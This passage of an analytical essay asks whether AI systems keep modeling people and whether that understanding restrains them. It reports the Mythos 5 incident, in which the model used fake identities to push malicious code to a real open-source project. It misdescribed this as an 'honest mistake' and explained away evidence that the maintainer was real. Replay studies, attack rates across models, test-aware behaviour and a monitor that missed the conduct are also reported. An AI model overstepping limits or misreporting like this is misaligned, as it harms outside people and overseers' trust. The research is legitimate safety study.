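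The study tested three base models and their post-trained counterparts on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. The table shows the total variation distance between the models' results and the real ones, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Guessing that every option was equally popular gave a distance of 0.271.

| Model | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
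|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made every model much worse at emulation but made the two larger models better at estimation. Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable post-trained model, had an estimation error of only 0.142. When the post-trained models emulated groups such as Democrats or Protestants, they exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, while the base models understated them.

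Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a starker version of the same split. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. On 100 survey questions, direct estimates of public opinion had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for estimates made by adding up simulated respondents' answers.

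The damage seems to come from particular kinds of training. In the OLMo-2 family, models' error in choosing options at stated odds rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.442. But Qwen2.5-Coder, made by training a base model on trillions more tokens that weren't instructions, had a slightly lower error than the original, 0.168 against 0.203. Extensive training on something else had left the ability intact. These tests measure only whether a model chooses randomly in the right proportions, though, so they are weak evidence about its understanding of people.

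These results suggest that post-trained models keep much of their knowledge about people but don't express it by default. That can't fully explain Psych-201, though. If post-training had only made models always give their most likely answer, that answer would still match what participants did as often as before, and Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often. But their test is closer to emulation than to estimation, so it may understate what post-trained models could predict if asked directly.

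An AI in charge of a dam would only need to estimate how many villagers would stay in their homes after a flood warning, not speak as one of them. But it would have to make that estimate without being asked. If post-trained models can answer questions about people well but don't use that ability unprompted, the weakness is in their effort to model people. Restraint that depends on the AI noticing harm unprompted could then fail even though the ability had survived.

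### Does training to reason make models better with people?

Some kinds of further training improve scores on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenToM, a set of stories about characters who know different things. The model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 83.1% with supervised fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, it reached 89.1% when the model reasoned in writing before answering and 78.7% when it didn't.

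Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, started from the same model and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained it on three other collections of stories and conversations, and it improved greatly on whichever ones it was trained on. On OpenToM, which it wasn't trained on, its accuracy was between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% before the training when it reasoned step by step. Training on one collection, ExploreToM, lowered its score on another from 27% to 14.5%.

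The choice of training material probably explains much of this disagreement. Zhong and colleagues checked eight popular collections and found that four had shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. In one of them, Hi-ToM, a model could answer 95% of questions by naming where an object was when a certain character left the room, without considering what anyone believed. Training on such material rewards a model for finding the shortcut. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model on ExploreToM, its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%.

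For an AI that no longer studied people, it matters more whether training on other subjects helps. Reasoning models mostly learn from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that such models coped better with altered versions of classic theory-of-mind tests. In a test about long chains of beliefs, Claude answered every question correctly with reasoning on and 92% with it off. The researchers think the models became more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than gaining a new kind of social understanding.

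By contrast, *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than similar models without reasoning training, and that limiting the length of their reasoning helped. On one test, reasoning models did much better when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options.

These tests also measure something different from Psych-201. A question about where Sally will look for her marble has a right answer that a careful reasoner can work out. Psych-201 measures how well a model predicts what real participants did, including when they were tired, biased or guessing. A model could therefore get better at deducing what a sensible person in Sally's position would believe while getting worse at predicting what a real crowd will do, and an AI planning an evacuation would need both abilities.

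### How the ability could still disappear

An AI could gradually lose its model of humans by retraining itself for long enough on goals that didn't involve people. Most of the experiments on forgetting involved only a few passes over one set of data. Joshi and colleagues went somewhat further, training a model on chemistry, tool use and law in turn without catastrophic forgetting, but that is still far less than decades of retraining, over which small losses could add up. If an AI retrained itself once a year and lost 1% of its remaining ability to predict people each time, it would have 74% left after thirty years and 37% after a hundred. The 1% is invented, since these experiments don't give a rate of loss for predicting people, and the true figure could be close to zero.

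An AI could easily keep the ability from fading by mixing some old text into its training or keeping a copy of its original weights, which would take very little storage. Even an AI with no concern for people might keep a copy in case it needed one. But the copy would help only if the working system consulted it, and a system that had lost most of its understanding of people might not recognize when to do so.

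Compression could remove the ability faster. A smaller model takes less computation to run, so an AI that managed millions of pumps might build small successors to control them. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets. A perfect match scored 100, and treating all answers as equally likely scored 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Scores generally rose with model size, and ten models scored below zero, including the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, at −21.4.

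Small size alone doesn't rule out understanding people. Zhong and colleagues raised a model with only 3 billion parameters to 83.0% on OpenToM by training it on such stories. But a small model has less room for abilities that its builder didn't ask for. de Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results in which distilled models, which learn by imitating larger ones, were notably worse than other reasoning models at tracking who knew what in a conversation. They had no satisfactory explanation, and some of these models may have been weaker overall. If the larger model demonstrated only how to run pumps, its successor would have even less chance to learn about people.

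An AI that designed its successors from scratch would have the most control over whether they understood people. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) show how much a builder's choices matter. They trained an 8-billion-parameter base model further on 21.4 million examples of human interaction, and its score on their tests of simulating people rose from 26.9 to 41.1. After more targeted training, it was best or tied for best on 8 of 23 tasks, more than any single leading commercial model. They chose a base model because training as a helpful assistant tends to make models too uniform and agreeable to stand in for real people.

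A builder interested only in dams would choose different data. But if it taught its successors engineering from human textbooks, they would probably still learn something about people, for the reasons Andreas gave. Hu and colleagues found that models' skill at predicting people's answers was closely correlated with their scores on a demanding test of general knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94). But all those models had learned from human text, so we can't infer from this correlation how well a successor would model people if it had learned engineering from sensors and simulations. Such a successor could become an excellent engineer without ever encountering a person's point of view.

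Finally, an AI could avoid forgetting by never changing its weights, but then it couldn't learn either, and its model of humans would go out of date. Even today's models may have a mild version of this problem. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with a survey from 2019, and point out that nobody knows whether such models represent the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

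The AI could make up for old weights by reading current news and reports, as assistants already do when they search the web. That would keep its model of people current without retraining, but someone would have to collect the information, and the AI would have to look at it. What it knew about people's opinions on taxes could be out of date within a few years, but people would still need air, water and sleep. An AI with a human model from 2026 could still work out in 2056 that a flood drowns people, but it might not know that a town had grown up below a dam.

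## Does understanding people restrain an agent that does not care about them?

An AI could model people very well and still give their interests no weight. Psychologists make a similar distinction between perspective-taking, which is imagining what someone else thinks or feels, and empathic concern, which is a feeling, such as sympathy or compassion, that makes someone want to help another person for that person's sake. A con artist has to imagine what a lonely widower wants to hear, but compassion for the widower would make it harder to cheat him.

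An AI's model of people could restrain it by itself only if understanding people produced concern for them, or something with the same effect. Experiments on people have tested a version of this idea.

### Does imagining someone's feelings make people care?

In a typical experiment, participants hear a broadcast interview with someone in trouble. Beforehand, the experimenters ask some to imagine how the person feels, some to imagine how they would feel in the same situation, and some to stay objective and detached. Others get no such instructions. Afterwards, everyone rates how compassionate, tender or sympathetic they felt. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) collected 177 effect sizes from 85 papers that compared at least two of these conditions.

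| Comparison | What it can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay objective vs. no instructions | Whether people feel concern by default | Staying objective reduced concern |
| Imagine the other's feelings vs. no instructions | Whether deliberate perspective-taking adds concern | No significant increase |
| Imagine oneself in the situation vs. no instructions | The same | Only three studies, too few to pool |
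| Imagine the other's feelings vs. stay objective | Whether the instructions make any difference | Large differences in many experiments |

In several experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants who imagined the other person's feelings reported more concern than the detached group by over one standard deviation, a very large difference. This difference alone doesn't show that taking someone's perspective makes people care, because detachment could have reduced concern instead. Comparisons with participants who received no instructions suggest that this is mostly what happens.

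People seem to feel some concern for a suffering person without being asked, and they can reduce it by trying to stay objective. In one experiment that McAuliffe and colleagues describe, participants with no instructions averaged 5.67 on a scale of concern from 1 to 7. Those who tried to stay objective averaged 5.07, about half a standard deviation lower but still above the middle of the scale.

These results give some support, in humans, to premise (5), that restraint toward people requires modeling them. If people care less when they avoid thinking about someone's feelings, a habit of avoiding such thoughts could weaken restraint. But the detached participants cared less even though they heard the same interview as everyone else and so presumably knew just as well that the person was suffering. And participants who tried hard to imagine the person's feelings didn't care significantly more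 than those left to themselves.

The evidence is limited because all of it comes from people's reports of their own feelings, and someone who has just agreed to be detached might report less sympathy to be consistent. Most participants were also college students. However, the findings held up under most of the nine methods that McAuliffe and colleagues used to estimate and correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results.

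Understanding people can also lead to enjoying their suffering, which is much worse than indifference. McAuliffe and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to feel pleasure than concern at the misfortunes of a group they saw as competing with their own. To enjoy a rival's misfortune, you have to understand that it hurts. They also cite experiments in which compassion training made people more helpful than other kinds of training did, but compassion training deliberately cultivates concern as well as any skill at reading others.

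### Offenders who can take another's view but don't do it automatically

People with psychopathy are a more extreme case, because many of them manipulate others skillfully while caring little about them. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, showed male prisoners pictures of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure facing one wall. Sometimes there were dots behind the figure, so it could see fewer than the prisoner could. The prisoners had to say how many dots they could see themselves, or how many the figure could see.

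When most people count the dots they can see in a scene, they slow down if a figure in the scene sees a different number, even though the question isn't about the figure. They seem to work out its view automatically. Prisoners who scored high on psychopathy didn't show this slowdown, but they performed much like other prisoners when asked directly for the figure's view. They could take another perspective when the task required it but were less likely to do so otherwise. Prisoners who slowed down less also tended to have more assault charges.

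The task may not measure perspective-taking. Santiesteban and colleagues (2014) replaced the figure with an arrow and found a similar slowdown, which suggests that people may just be following the direction the figure or arrow points. Even if the task does measure perspective-taking, the link with assault charges could run either way. These men may hurt people partly because other people's points of view don't occur to them, or they may never have formed the habit of considering those points of view because they didn't care about other people.

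If an AI harmed people because it failed to notice them, prompting it to think about them would help only if it already gave their interests some weight.

### Would a mind that fully understood others be kind?

The philosopher David Pearce, who argues for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks anyone who completely understood others would also be benevolent toward them. In his view, someone who knows every fact about another person's pain but not what it feels like doesn't fully understand it. He compares a mind that did understand to people with mirror-touch synesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. If you felt a stranger's burn as you feel your own, you would have the same reason to pull the stranger's hand out of the fire as you would to pull out your own.

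Pearce doubts that digital computers can be conscious, so he thinks a digital AI would lack this kind of understanding however well it predicted people. He therefore doesn't conclude that AI will be kind.

The usual reply to Pearce is that he assumes a mind models others with the same machinery it uses for itself. Yudkowsky argued in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) that people do this because human brains are so alike that the easiest way to predict what another person will do is to put your own brain in that person's place. A mind with a different design could feel no pain itself and still predict perfectly that someone will scream.

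Language models may fall between these two designs. Marks and colleagues suggest that much of the machinery a language model uses to represent human characters may also produce the assistant's own conduct. But a model can use the same machinery to write a convincing torturer, so sharing it doesn't guarantee kindness. Human torturers also share much of their machinery with their victims, and can use it to work out what will hurt most. Pearce could answer that a torturer's understanding is incomplete, but if every cruel agent counts as failing to understand, no example of cruelty could count against the theory. The ordinary sense of understanding, the ability to predict people accurately, is the one that matters for predicting what an AI will do.

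Researchers have tried to build in some of the connection that Pearce describes. Carauleanu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gave language models pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else. They then trained the models to reduce the difference between their internal activity on the two prompts:

L = ‖a_self − a_other‖²

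where a_self and a_other are the activations on the two prompts. The idea is that a model which represents others much as it represents itself will find it harder to deceive them.

In the main test, a burglar asked the model which of two rooms held the more valuable object. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the deceptive answer 73.6% of the time before training and 17.2% after. For two larger models, with 27 billion and 78 billion parameters, the rate fell from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7%, respectively.

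The drop in deception is large, but the test measures honesty, and answering honestly meant helping a burglar. A model that cared about the owner might have kept lying. The training also doesn't directly reward treating anyone's interests as important. It makes two patterns of activity more alike, which could reduce deception just because the model stops distinguishing its own goals from the burglar's. The test doesn't show whether the training would make an AI reluctant to harm someone who stood in the way of a task.

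### Ruthless by default?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) built with known methods would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its goals, indifferent to whether anyone lived or died. He expects this unless someone works out how to make ASI reluctant to harm people. He agrees that today's language models don't act this way, so he has to explain why their conduct is a poor guide to how ASI would behave.

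Byrnes starts from the fact that impressive achievements don't happen by chance. If an AI can run a company for years or establish a new science, something must explain how it finds the right actions among the vast number of wrong ones. He considers two explanations realistic. One is imitation, in which an AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does that. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which an AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfill them.

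Searching for actions that achieve a goal makes an AI ruthless, because the search will find any route its designers failed to rule out. Imitating people doesn't have this effect, since most of the people an AI copies aren't ruthless. An AI that is punished for lying may learn only that it's bad to get caught lying. If an AI's goal is to maximize the chance that someone is happy, drugging that person by force might score very well, and a better model of the person would help the AI choose the dose.

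Byrnes thinks that language models get almost all their abilities from imitating people, and that imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. Superintelligence would therefore have to come from a search for what works, either in a new kind of AI or in language models that developers had changed to rely on that search. If he is right, the good conduct of today's models is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Today's models copied that conduct from people who had some concern for others, and it wouldn't last once AI's abilities came from search instead.

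A commenter on the essay objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language model training, so it is risky to assume that nearly all the models' abilities come from pretraining. This weakens Byrnes's claim about where current abilities come from, but if he is right about reinforcement learning, it also means that today's models are already becoming more ruthless. The same commenter suggested that a model might keep human-like goals as it became better at pursuing them, because it started out by imitating people. Humans pursue long-term goals too, and most of them aren't ruthless.

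Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. Suppose we seal millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and expect them to invent new sciences, as humans did. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that this method would have to select for what works, or errors would pile up. Over time, this selection would dilute what the models had first learned from people.

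But human civilization also kept the ideas that worked, for thousands of years, and most people didn't lose their concern for one another. Byrnes accepts this and credits the social instincts that evolution gave humans. His argument is therefore about what happens if developers do nothing effective to supply concern, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to supply it. The argument gives good reason to think that concern won't follow automatically from ability, but much less reason to think that a model trained first on human text and then to achieve goals would lose all the concern it had picked up.

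### The Mythos 5 incident

The July 2026 incident shows what a capable model did when its task conflicted with the interests of real people. In a cybersecurity exercise, UK AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what models can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as including unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations.

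XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded, without adequately checking, that the target network used software from a public project, and tried to get harmful code into that project. An outside developer noticed and warned the others. Mythos 5 kept defending its changes under a false identity, described the problem as an "honest mistake" and tried again. Nobody approved the code, and the model stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

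Mythos 5 had no power over these people, and its attack needed the approval of the maintainer, the person who looks after the project. Premise (2), that agents model people because the agents' success depends on them, therefore predicts that Mythos 5 would model the maintainer closely, and to some extent it did. It adapted its story when reviewers objected and invented other people to add pressure, which takes some idea of what a reviewer will find reassuring.

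It was harder to establish what the agent understood about the harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, as of August, AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional.

### Replaying the attack

To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program, which had no internet access, simulated the responses to the model's actions, so no replay could affect anyone.

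Each edit added hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real human unconnected to the test, or that the model was using the real internet. At each level of editing, the researchers recorded whether Mythos 5 continued the attack. They also asked it separately, at each level, whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

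Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they found concerning, but it did not attack in the other 22. Sixteen pieces of information about who would be affected had not stopped the model once, so in this setting an explicit prohibition restrained it far better than knowledge of the harm did.

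Rules didn't always work either. In some versions of the original exercise, the instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to use it anyway in 7 of 10 such runs.

Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

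### Did the model ignore the harm or explain it away?

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote as they worked, and found signs that the models sometimes overlooked the harm, sometimes accepted it and sometimes convinced themselves that nobody real was involved.

The models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in between 11% and 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model. The omission in the other runs looks like a lapse in modeling effort, similar to Llama-3.1-8B's failure to apply what it knew about a character's beliefs, although a model may consider harm without writing it down.

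XenoSpectrum reports that recognizing the harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. In some of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues examined, a model gave up a plan against one target after considering the harm, but later attacked the maintainer.

When models did consider the harm, they often concluded that the people or the environment were simulated. Mythos 5 gave particularly bad reasons. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. But human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too. By Bayes' rule, evidence E should change the odds that the maintainer was simulated (S) and not real (R) only as far as it is more likely in one case than in the other:

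P(S | E) / P(R | E) = [P(S) / P(R)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | R)]

If the file is equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated, the last term is 1. If a model's odds were 4 to 1 that the maintainer was real, finding the file should leave them unchanged.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Every model used some, and Mythos 5 used the most. All these justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support it.

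Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task. The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. The maintainer was real, so a model that reasoned badly was more likely to conclude that the maintainer was simulated than a model that reasoned well. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models. If it had just been bad at reasoning, the weaker models should have done at least as badly.

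Before the replays came out, Anthropic had reached a similar diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which attributes this incident and three earlier ones to failures of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An AI that is willing to do harm can recognize that people are in its way and proceed anyway, while an AI whose reasoning is biased toward completing its task may have some concern for people but conclude that the ones in its way don't exist.

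Motivated reasoning could therefore disable the kind of restraint whose loss is the main concern in the argument about power, and it could do so long before an AI had any power. It also affects some of the AI's beliefs about people more than others. An AI that depends on people has to be right about how they will respond, but it can still succeed if it is wrong about whether they will suffer. When Mythos 5 misjudged what a reviewer would accept, the reviewer rejected the code and the model could adjust, but nothing corrected its mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated.

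This also makes oversight harder. After a separate incident with the same model, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system, which reviews a model's work afterwards, probably wouldn't have flagged the behavior, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favored finishing tasks too strongly, which is roughly the pressure Byrnes describes. They call their evidence for this indirect because they don't have details of how Anthropic trained the model. The replays also cover only one kind of situation and rely heavily on what models write about their own reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behavior.

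### One hundred other scenarios

To check whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. In each one, a model had already failed several times and could go after outsiders instead of its assigned target. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it didn't.

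| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

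The two models that never attempted delivery had different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly found, or expected, that an attack wouldn't work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might well attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to the two later OpenAI models.

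The reason that looks better, "out of scope or harmful", combines staying within instructions with avoiding harm. A model that stays within its instructions may be following a rule without any concern for the people affected. In one run, Opus 5 described attacking an outside project as "categorically out of scope", which is a statement about the exercise. An AI that stopped modeling humans could still show this kind of restraint, but only as long as the rule covered the situation and the AI had a reason to follow it.

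The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, its output correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated, since the whole environment was simulated. It might behave differently with real people. It still went beyond its instructions in about a third of runs.

### Why did newer models do better?

Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized that they were being tested.

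Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility far more often. Based on replays of the incident, the researchers also think Opus 5.5 may have done better than earlier models partly because it suspected an alignment test. That suspicion generally led models not to attack.

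Later models have not made this easier to settle. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports how often models in Anthropic's automated audits internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. This happened in 32% of audits for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the latest model's behavior. Without that estimate, we can't tell how much of a fall in attacks would remain if a model believed that nobody was checking.

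Both explanations could be partly true, but they have different implications for a powerful AI. If training gave the newer models more concern for outsiders, or a firmer habit of staying within bounds, that might persist when nobody was watching. If they held back because they had worked out what their evaluators were looking for, then understanding people did restrain them, but only by helping them predict what those people would notice and do about it. An AI with no concern for anyone could show the same restraint, and it would have no reason to continue once its power was secure.

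## Would an AI that cared about people keep its model of them accurate?

An AI that cares about people has a reason to learn about them even if it doesn't need them, because it can't give weight to what they want without some idea of what that is. The AI in the port example counted only output, so it stopped predicting its crew after automation, when a prediction was worth only 0.1 units of output and used up 3.

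### The automated port, with concern

Suppose the AI also values the crew's welfare. The machines now do the work, and the AI must either retire the crew on full pay or keep them in jobs they might enjoy. It thinks there is a 0.8 chance they would rather retire. The plan they prefer is worth 50 to the AI, in the same units as the port's output, and the other is worth 0.

| The AI's choice | Crew want to retire (0.8) | Crew want to work (0.2) | Average |
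|---|---|---|---|
| Retire them without finding out | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Keep them on without finding out | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Find out, then choose | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Finding out is worth 10, as much as predicting a strike was when the port depended on the crew. If finding out still uses up 3, the AI should do it.

A little concern might not be enough, however. If a matching plan is worth w to the AI, and its best guess is right with probability p, then:

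value of finding out = w(1 − p)

If the AI's guess has a probability p of 0.8 of being right, and finding out reduces value by 3, the AI should find out only if w, the value it places on a matching plan, is more than 15. An AI that valued a matching plan at 10 would care about the crew but still guess, and it would guess wrong one time in five.

An AI that cared about the crew would also have a reason to keep its model of them up to date. Suppose it learns what they want, and each year there is a 5% chance that they change their minds. After one year, its information is 95% reliable, so asking again would improve that year's plan by only 2.5 on average, which is too little to justify asking. After two years, the improvement would be 4.75, which is enough. If the AI never asked again, its information would be about 80% reliable after five years, no better than its original guess.

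The AI would also need a different kind of model. When it needed labor, it could ignore whether the crane operators were lonely, unless loneliness led to strikes. If it values their welfare, their loneliness directly affects how good a plan is, so a model that leaves it out would misjudge some plans. This holds only if the AI values welfare itself. An AI that valued high scores on a weekly satisfaction survey would only have to predict the scores.

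### Does caring change what power does to people?

Four studies of people in romantic relationships suggest that an AI that cared about people might keep its model of them accurate. Power was associated with less perspective-taking among participants who were relatively focused on themselves, but had no clear effect on those more focused on others. The researchers measured this focus in several ways, including how grateful people felt toward their partners and how they would divide points with a stranger.

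In two of the studies, 154 students kept diaries for one or two weeks. Each night they rated who held more power in the relationship that day and how much they tried to see things from their partner's perspective. The self-focused students reported trying less on days when they felt more powerful.

In another study, 72 couples discussed a source of conflict for five minutes, with one partner randomly put in charge. Afterwards, each person rated their own emotions and guessed their partner's. The table shows the average correlation between the guesses and the partners' own ratings.

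| Participants | Partner in charge | Participant in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Self-focused | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Other-focused | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The self-focused participants read their partners as accurately as the other participants did when they had to follow the partner's lead, so they didn't lack the ability. But they lost almost all of that accuracy when they were in charge. We would expect this if they paid attention mainly to protect themselves, while the others paid attention partly for their partner's sake.

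The evidence is fragile, though. Only 22 participants in the couples experiment counted as self-focused, and the researchers excluded 34 people who said both partners had been in charge. The diaries can't show that power caused the drop in effort. The remaining study used the same kind of writing exercise as *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, whose result for the sarcastic email did not replicate in a much larger sample.

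*Power and Social Information Processing*, a wider review by Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, reaches a similar conclusion. It suggests that people who see their power as a responsibility toward others tend to read other people more accurately than those who see it as an opportunity for themselves. The causation could partly run the other way, since people who easily notice what others need may come to feel responsible for them.

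NYU Stern's *The Best Decisions Include Different Perspectives and are Made with Power* reports that, in other experiments, neither power nor perspective-taking alone led to the best or fairest decisions. In two of the experiments, powerful people explained their decisions more candidly and respectfully if they also took others' perspectives or had to account for what they decided. In a third, combining power with perspective-taking helped pairs working on a problem face to face share critical information and reach more accurate decisions.

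Only one of these two additions, perspective-taking, would be available to an AI with secure power. Accountability requires somebody who can demand an explanation and do something about a bad one. An AI that nobody could hold to account would consider people's perspectives only if it wanted to.

### Who would tell the AI that it was wrong?

Needing people also gives the AI feedback on its model of them. When the port depended on the crew and the AI wrongly expected them to work, output fell from 100 to 20, and the AI would almost certainly have noticed. If it now retires a crew who wanted to keep working, the cranes run as smoothly as before. The crew could be miserable for years without affecting any number the AI needs to run the port.

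The crew could complain, but people often don't correct the powerful. In three studies of pairs making decisions together, people contributed less when a powerful partner behaved confidently, because they took the confidence as a sign of competence. They deferred even when the partner was wrong, though somewhat less if the partner's manner was also open. An AI that had been right about cranes, tides and contracts for thirty years would probably seem very competent, so the crew might assume it was right about them too.

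The powerful may also ignore the corrections they do get. Tobore cites research in which power made people overconfident and so less willing to take advice. In the port, overconfidence would keep the AI from even asking. If it believed that its guesses were right 95% of the time, finding out would seem to be worth only 2.5, less than the 3 it would give up by asking. If its guesses were actually right 60% of the time, finding out would be worth 20. The AI would care about the crew as much as before, but it would see no reason to check its guesses because it overrated them.

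An AI might also prefer not to know what people want. If it had already begun converting the crew's workshops, it might explain away inconvenient evidence that the crew wanted to keep working, as Mythos 5 did with signs that the maintainer was real.

### Imagining and asking

The AI could try to work out what the crew want by putting itself in their place. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether this works for people. Participants did tasks such as identifying emotions from faces, spotting fake smiles and predicting a spouse's preferences, and the researchers told some of them to adopt the other person's perspective. In a separate survey, 68% of people predicted that this would improve accuracy. On average, it slightly reduced accuracy (Cohen's d = −0.23, 95% interval −0.32 to −0.13).

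The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements. Some used any strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes either writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it or asking their partner about the statements.

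| Strategy | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | Predictions they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about all 20 statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Surprisingly, the people who asked hardly noticed that it helped. On average, they got 3.7 more answers right than people who used any strategy, but they rated their confidence about the same. An agent that can't tell how much it gains from asking may stop when asking becomes a nuisance.

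These couples had plenty of old information about each other, and putting more effort into modeling each other from it didn't make them more accurate. Asking would have helped keep their models up to date. A caring AI could make the same mistake by running ever more detailed simulations of a crew it last spoke to thirty years ago. It might be much better than a spouse at drawing conclusions from old records, but those records might not show that the crew had since changed their minds.

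Eyal and colleagues point out that everyone in their experiments was already trying to predict what another person thought. Imagining someone's perspective could still help people who otherwise wouldn't consider it. A prompt to consider the people affected might therefore help an AI that knows about a harm but doesn't think of it, even if the prompt gave it no new information.

Asking has limits too. Participants who could ask about only half of the statements did better on those but no better than usual on the rest, because the researchers had chosen statements whose answers were unrelated. An AI would therefore need to know what to ask about. The crew's answers might also be unreliable, since people who rely on an AI for their homes and pensions might say they like its plans in order to stay on good terms with it.

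### Conitzer's ants

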